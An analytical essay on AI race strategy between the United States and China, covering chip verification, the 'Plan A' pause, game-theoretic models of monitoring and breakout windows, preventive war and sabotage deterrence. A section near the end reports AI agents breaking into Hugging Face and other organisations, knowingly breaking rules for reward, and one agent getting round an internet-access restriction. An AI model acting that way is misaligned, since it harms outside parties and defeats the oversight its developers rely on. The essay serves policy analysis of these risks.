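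If testers examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance rises to over 99 percent if 5,000 devices are compromised, and falls to 0.1 percent if only one is. Sampling would therefore work well against a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. It would do little to stop theft, because one compromised device could be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

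No version of this hardware would detect chips that were made without it. A country could make such chips in secret or stockpile old ones, so governments would still need to track chips and spy on each other.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose risk estimates Gan used in his work on racing companies, published its own proposal, *AI 2040*. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

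Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set out four principles in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026): the countries would buy time, make AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the slowdown reversible. Publishing research would weaken the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors could not leak what is already public. It would also give away much of the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo accepts this, but most advocates of a longer American lead would not.

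He estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. He expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. American companies are investing roughly $800 billion in data centres in 2026, so at that rate the added cost would be $0.8–8 billion a year. Aarne and Petrie illustrate their paired processors with a higher overhead, which rises from 5 to 10 percent, but even that is small compared with the cost of racing.

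The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Semafor reports criticism from people who reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects on more practical grounds that the plan is detailed about making computing power visible but lacks any procedure for making decisions. Such an agreement would need one because somebody has to decide whether a suspicious finding is a violation and when it is safe to restart.

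### Why time runs out during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether an agreement like Plan A could hold. His answer depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to detect and respond to a breakout. As in his earlier paper, he used Claude to help with the algebra and code.

The follower in his example is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With research at a constant speed a and a starting gap G, the catch-up time is:

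T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

During an agreed pause, both countries stop trying to build more capable systems, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement after two years starts from the same capability as on the first day, but with 16 times as much computing power. It would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader's visible advantage would be the same, but the leader would have less than half the time to respond.

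Gan then asks whether both countries would accept the monitoring needed to prevent this. Each can pause or advance, with these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

He calculates the payoffs from a few chosen values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, and the countries expect to share it equally unless one gets away with a breakout. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and racing lowers it by 0.8. Cooperation is therefore worth (1 − 0.1)(1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth (1 − 0.4)(1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

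Let C be the payoff from cooperation, T now the payoff from a successful breakout, and R the payoff from a race. Monitoring of intensity m discovers a breakout within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If it does, the other country restarts its programme and both get R. Cheating does not pay as long as m is at least ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and a country refuses to pay more than it gains from cooperating. Both conditions can be met only if:

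ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

With η at 27, the right side is 0.0556 findings a month, so the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The next table shows what happens as the pause goes on. Its last column is the gain from cooperation left after a country pays for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost of monitoring | Gain left |
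|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Even before then, the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both countries might race if each expects the other to.

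The timing matters because most of the advantage of a joint pause over a pause by the leader alone comes in the second year. In Gan's simulation, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers that to 27 percent, but the leader could reach 29 percent by pausing alone for as long as it stays ahead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. However, this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on anyway, the chance of catastrophe after the same 24-month pause is 79 percent.

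### What investment does to the deadline

Changing one assumption at a time moves the last date at which cooperation can hold:

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
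| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never starts |

A leader with more computing power has longer to respond, which supports part of the case for outspending. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Gan also calculates how far behind a follower must be for an agreement to start if it learns nothing from the leader. The minimum is 11.6 months with equal compute, 7.3 months with half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months with a quarter.

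In his example, protecting secrets delays the follower more than slowing its hardware does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months.

A richer leader may also expect to win more, which makes an agreement harder to sustain. If the leader would get 60 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from sharing and more from a successful breakout. Deterring the follower then takes an 11.15-month window. Gan treats the size of the lead and the leader's winnings separately, but combining his formulas shows that a larger share requires a larger lead. The follower with a quarter of the leader's compute and no diffusion had to be 4.9 months behind, but it has to be 10.4 months behind if the leader's share rises to 60 percent.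 A leader that used its lead to demand this larger share would therefore have to double the lead to keep an agreement possible.

Gan does not vary the cost of racing, but his formulas show what economic strain would do. If racing costs the follower 1.0 instead of 0.8, its gain from cooperating rises from 1.5 to 1.7, which makes cheating less tempting. A response window of 4.6 months is then enough, and cooperation can last nearly to month 30. This is the model's best support for outspending.

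The benefit disappears if the follower is too strained to punish the leader for breaking the agreement. When racing costs the follower 1.2, it gets 0.6 after a breakout by the leader whether it restarts or does nothing. At any higher cost it would do nothing, so the leader could cheat without fear of retaliation, and no amount of monitoring would prevent it. The agreement therefore needs a follower that is strained enough to want it but would still restart after a breakout.

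The leader's spending after signing can also shorten the agreement. The example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, but if the leader keeps adding chips, its secret programme would also go faster. When Gan accounts for this and counts a year of full-speed progress as decisive, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. Spending before an agreement can create strain and a lead, but building data centres during the pause leaves both sides less time to catch a violation.

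### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. He chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. He solves the decision at a single review date, with no false alarms or renegotiation. Compute grows at a fixed rate in his model, so neither country chooses how much to invest in response to the agreement. The strain calculation above therefore shows what higher costs would do, but not whether a leader could or would impose them.

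Gan's price for monitoring looks too high for what it buys. At the start of the pause, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring, more than the 0.80 it would pay to race. Kokotajlo expects verification hardware to add at most 1 percent to the cost of a data centre, and Coe and Vaynman think the budgetary cost of inspection is typically negligible. Kokotajlo's figure covers declared sites and not the search for hidden ones, but the gap between his estimate and Gan's is very large. If monitoring cost a tenth of Gan's price, a three-week response window would be enough to deter cheating.

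The example is also too hopeful because Gan leaves out the harm inspections do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. The last column of the pause table shows how much of this harm the agreement could withstand. Harm of 0.3 to each country would end cooperation at about month 12, and harm above 0.64 would prevent an agreement.

Deterrence is also a weak standard. The monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable at the start would detect only 32 percent of breakouts in time. Even if the countries put everything they gain from cooperating into monitoring, they would detect 49 percent in time. A government that feared for its survival would probably want a higher detection rate.

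The example also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A breakout is worth attempting only if a country can use a temporary lead, for example in an attack or as a threat.

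More danger does not always make the agreement easier to keep. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those from the simulation, where racing is catastrophic 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than rejoin the race. The leader therefore can't credibly threaten to restart until safety research has made racing less deadly, so cooperation becomes possible only at month 6.1. It ends at month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

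The finding that the window shrinks depends on fewer assumptions. As long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing while the leader stands still, a secret programme that starts later will catch up faster. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years.

Kokotajlo has anticipated part of this problem. He expects that if a deal collapsed, the countries could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed, so he wants them to destroy any data centres built in the meantime. But a country that has decided to cheat would be unlikely to destroy its own, so its rival would need a way to destroy them. His wish to let other countries catch up makes the problem worse. Gan finds that no agreement between equals can start if a six-month lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

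The countries could also stop adding chips during the pause, so that a growing stock of chips would not limit how long it could last. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the period between the wars, when the great powers could have made limits on tanks and other army vehicles easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A freeze on AI chips would cost less, but the United States has more data centres under construction than any other country and would have to give up the most.

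## Accidents, sabotage and lost time while pressure builds

Pressure on a rival takes time to work, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. McGuire wants to extend the American lead over China from eight months to 18 or 24, and expects China to want limits only then. Even if Chinese developers stopped work, the United States would need ten months to get 18 months ahead. If they continued at half the American speed, it would need 20 months. McGuire estimates that AI capabilities double every four months. At that rate, after those 20 months American systems would be 32 times as capable as when the policy began, and Chinese systems almost six times as capable. If each month of the race carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk over 20 months would be 18 percent.

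A rival that sees itself falling behind might also decide not to wait.

### Attacking before it is too late

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why two states can go to war even when both know of a settlement they would prefer. Suppose one state expects to become weaker. The other can offer it generous terms today, but will have an incentive to demand more once it is stronger, and nothing can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

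Let w be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the declining state's chance of victory is about to fall. In Powell's model, a state that cares enough about the future fights if:

Δ(1 − w) > w

Suppose a follower would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war today but only 10 percent after the leader's next advance, and any war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent of the prize, to the follower. After the advance, the leader could get 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, by fighting and would accept no less, which leaves the follower at most 28 percent. The leader would let the follower keep 32 percent for good to prevent a war, but the follower can't rely on that promise.

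| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of victory that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

An all-out nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half of what they are competing for, so by this reasoning neither country has a motive to start one. A cyberattack or a strike on a few data centres is more plausible, because the attacker might expect the damage to stay limited.

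The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the example, a sudden fall of 30 points meets the condition, but three falls of 10 points do not, as long as the two sides can adjust their terms after each one. Slowly outspending a rival is therefore less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden jump, such as one from AI systems that rapidly design better successors. But a leader that invests heavily in AI research may not be able to choose whether its gains are slow or sudden.

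Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a study with Alexandre Debs of power shifts that result from a state's own military investment. War requires uncertainty about the investment, because if rivals can see it perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. This is a problem for a strategy of outspending, since the leader won't attempt a decisive build-up that rivals can both see and threaten to attack. A build-up they can't see puts no pressure on them but may still cause a war. AI investment is partly visible, since rivals can see data centres being built but not the discovery of a better training method.

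Historical evidence is hard to use here. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test requires some measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, as well as how it did change.

Powell describes a second route to war, which bears more directly on economic strain. Two states may be able to deter each other, but only by spending heavily on arms forever. If that permanent burden is greater than the losses from fighting, at least one of them prefers war, even though neither expects to become weaker. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union, so the side under less strain can also be tempted to escape the expense by fighting.

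A display of strength does not always settle matters peacefully either. In Kydd's model, racing can lower the risk of war by revealing which side can bear the cost. Powell's counterexample is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could stop a dangerous AI project without a full-scale war. A state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Its rivals have reason to sabotage the project before either happens. They could begin with covert operations that degrade training runs and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. Expecting this, no state would dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement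 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

MAIM would give the follower a way to hurt a leader that is far ahead, which McGuire's plan does not. In the cheap race described earlier, the two sides fell 10 short of a deal. If the leader expected to lose another 10 to sabotage, that would be just enough to make a deal possible. The threat would give the leader a reason to accept limits, whereas outspending mainly gives the follower one.

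Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat is believable. They think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They take the danger more seriously if one side's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. Hendrycks and colleagues can point to cases in which people seriously considered such attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people are tempted to attack than that governments actually do.

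Deterrence could also become less stable as security improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see an advantage in MAIM because it slows both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Gan's example suggested that a leader trying to protect its advantage can delay the follower more by keeping secrets from it than by slowing the growth of its computing power, but precautions against spies would also keep out saboteurs.

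States would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that neither defining that threshold nor monitoring rival projects has a purely technical solution. They recommend that states explain their escalation plans in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests a problem with this openness, because access that reassures a rival can also help it plan an attack.

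### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government programme to build superintelligence first, on the model of the project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind such a programme are also reasons not to start it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. To do so, its AI must improve too fast for rivals to keep up, and must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
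2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. Rivals would therefore see the programme as a threat to their existence and have reason to attack it before it succeeds.
4. A system that can defeat the strongest militaries would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. Very fast progress leaves them little time to learn how to control it, and a race leaves them even less.
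5. If they do keep control, the few people in charge gain the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. An American victory could then destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.
6. Both governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and should race only if they expect the other to.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend the first two claims. They say only that anyone who accepts them should accept the rest.

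They consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the leader has no need to race them. The leader might keep its programme secret, but rivals could notice the energy use, the construction and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

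The sixth claim describes what Jervis called a stag hunt, in which fear of the other side is the only obstacle to restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a table that gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They seem to have swapped the payoffs for the other two outcomes, since in their table a state does better by holding back even when its rival races. With those payoffs switched back, a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even rough verification could be enough.

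That result depends on them seeing little value in winning alone. If a government valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever its rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

In another of their examples, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, so it builds. Verification would make holding back the better choice if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

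### What defenders of pressure can answer

Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence would be decisive, but he thinks China would accept American terms rather than attack once it was clearly losing. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war and then either intimidate China or overthrow its government at acceptable cost. Powell's model adds another difficulty, because Aschenbrenner wants the United States to promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would have to believe that promise just as the United States became strong enough to break it. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help states make binding commitments, but that would solve the problem only if the technology arrived before the shift in power.

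McGuire and Anthropic want a lead of one or two years, which need not come as a sudden leap or let the United States disarm China. Such a lead gives China less reason to attack, but also less reason to accept limits, because it can expect to survive without them. For their strategy to work, the lead must frighten China enough that it wants an agreement, but not so much that it prefers sabotage or war. No evidence yet shows how long the lead would have to be, or whether any length would work.

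In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers what happens if a decisive advantage is out of reach. The United States could end the race well ahead and still be unable to impose its will, as it was in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents. Or the two countries could end up in a Cold War-style stand-off with more powerful weapons on both sides. Mateusz adds that an AI system might be able to devastate civilisation but not to reliably give anyone victory.

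Rendall and colleagues question another of Katzke and Futerman's claims, that governments understand what is at stake. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is clear evidence of it, which makes both preventive attacks and precautions less likely. They see little public sign that China is racing to build it, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. They also emphasise that the United States could lose. A country that starts a race to gain leverage may therefore end up giving a rival that leverage.

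### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner also argues that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work. This is the best argument for staying ahead, but spending the lead on safety leaves less of it to put pressure on China. If the lead were 24 months and China kept advancing, American developers could spend six months on slower, safer work before the lead fell below the 18 months that McGuire thinks would bring China to an agreement. The United States could avoid choosing between safety work and pressure if China signed first and both countries then slowed down, but the most capable systems would go without the extra safety work until China signed.

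AI companies have also had to slow down without any agreement. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards that training has taught them to seek. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training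 of its most capable models after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A complete two-week halt would use up about 6 percent of an eight-month lead, and OpenAI's first pause was only partial. The leader can therefore exercise some caution now, without a longer lead or a treaty. But these companies stopped after their agents had already broken into outside systems or got past restrictions, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether they would stop in time to prevent something worse.

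Such incidents would be more dangerous under MAIM. If runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for deliberate sabotage. The two countries plan to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which could help prevent that mistake if the company noticed the break-in quickly enough to report it.

### Whether fear works better than strain

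In the bargaining condition, danger and expense both make an agreement more attractive. When the follower is close to giving up, its costs stop mattering to the leader, but the leader's own AI is still dangerous. A leader that believes its AI is dangerous has a reason to accept limits even if it is winning easily.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the usual example of danger bringing rivals together. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviets agreed to remove them. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had been stuck for years, partly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. The treaty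 avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests legal, since each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory.

Advocates of pressure can fairly point out that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and that the Soviet Union backed down. But fear of war explains the hotline the two countries later agreed to much better than economic strain does, because a hotline saves no money. Economic strain is also a poor explanation for their test ban, since both went on testing underground. Fear of radioactive fallout, which crosses borders, helps to explain why they banned the tests that spread it most widely.

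But the agreements did not end the arms race. The Soviet Union kept building missiles, and in 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze each side's missile and bomber numbers. Shared fear had made the competition somewhat safer without limiting the size of either arsenal. The American and Chinese plan for an incident channel resembles the hotline, but the two countries have not agreed to anything like the test ban.

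Waiting for AI to cause a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would be reckless, because that crisis could easily have ended in war. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case where the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the containment of Cold War proxy conflicts partly to direct communication, having hours to make decisions, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They warn that AI could give leaders less time to decide.

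Leaders who mainly fear the technology have a reason to restrain it together, while those who mainly fear that the other side will get it first have a reason to hurry or to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. A strategy of pressure is meant to make the rival more afraid of losing, so it strengthens the fear that is less useful for safety.

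Rendall and colleagues would address the other fear by sharing safety research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Sharing research requires no treaty or inspectors. It would not necessarily slow anyone down, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a small improvement in safety could even encourage a state to deploy sooner. But it could make the race less dangerous while governments argue about how to end it.
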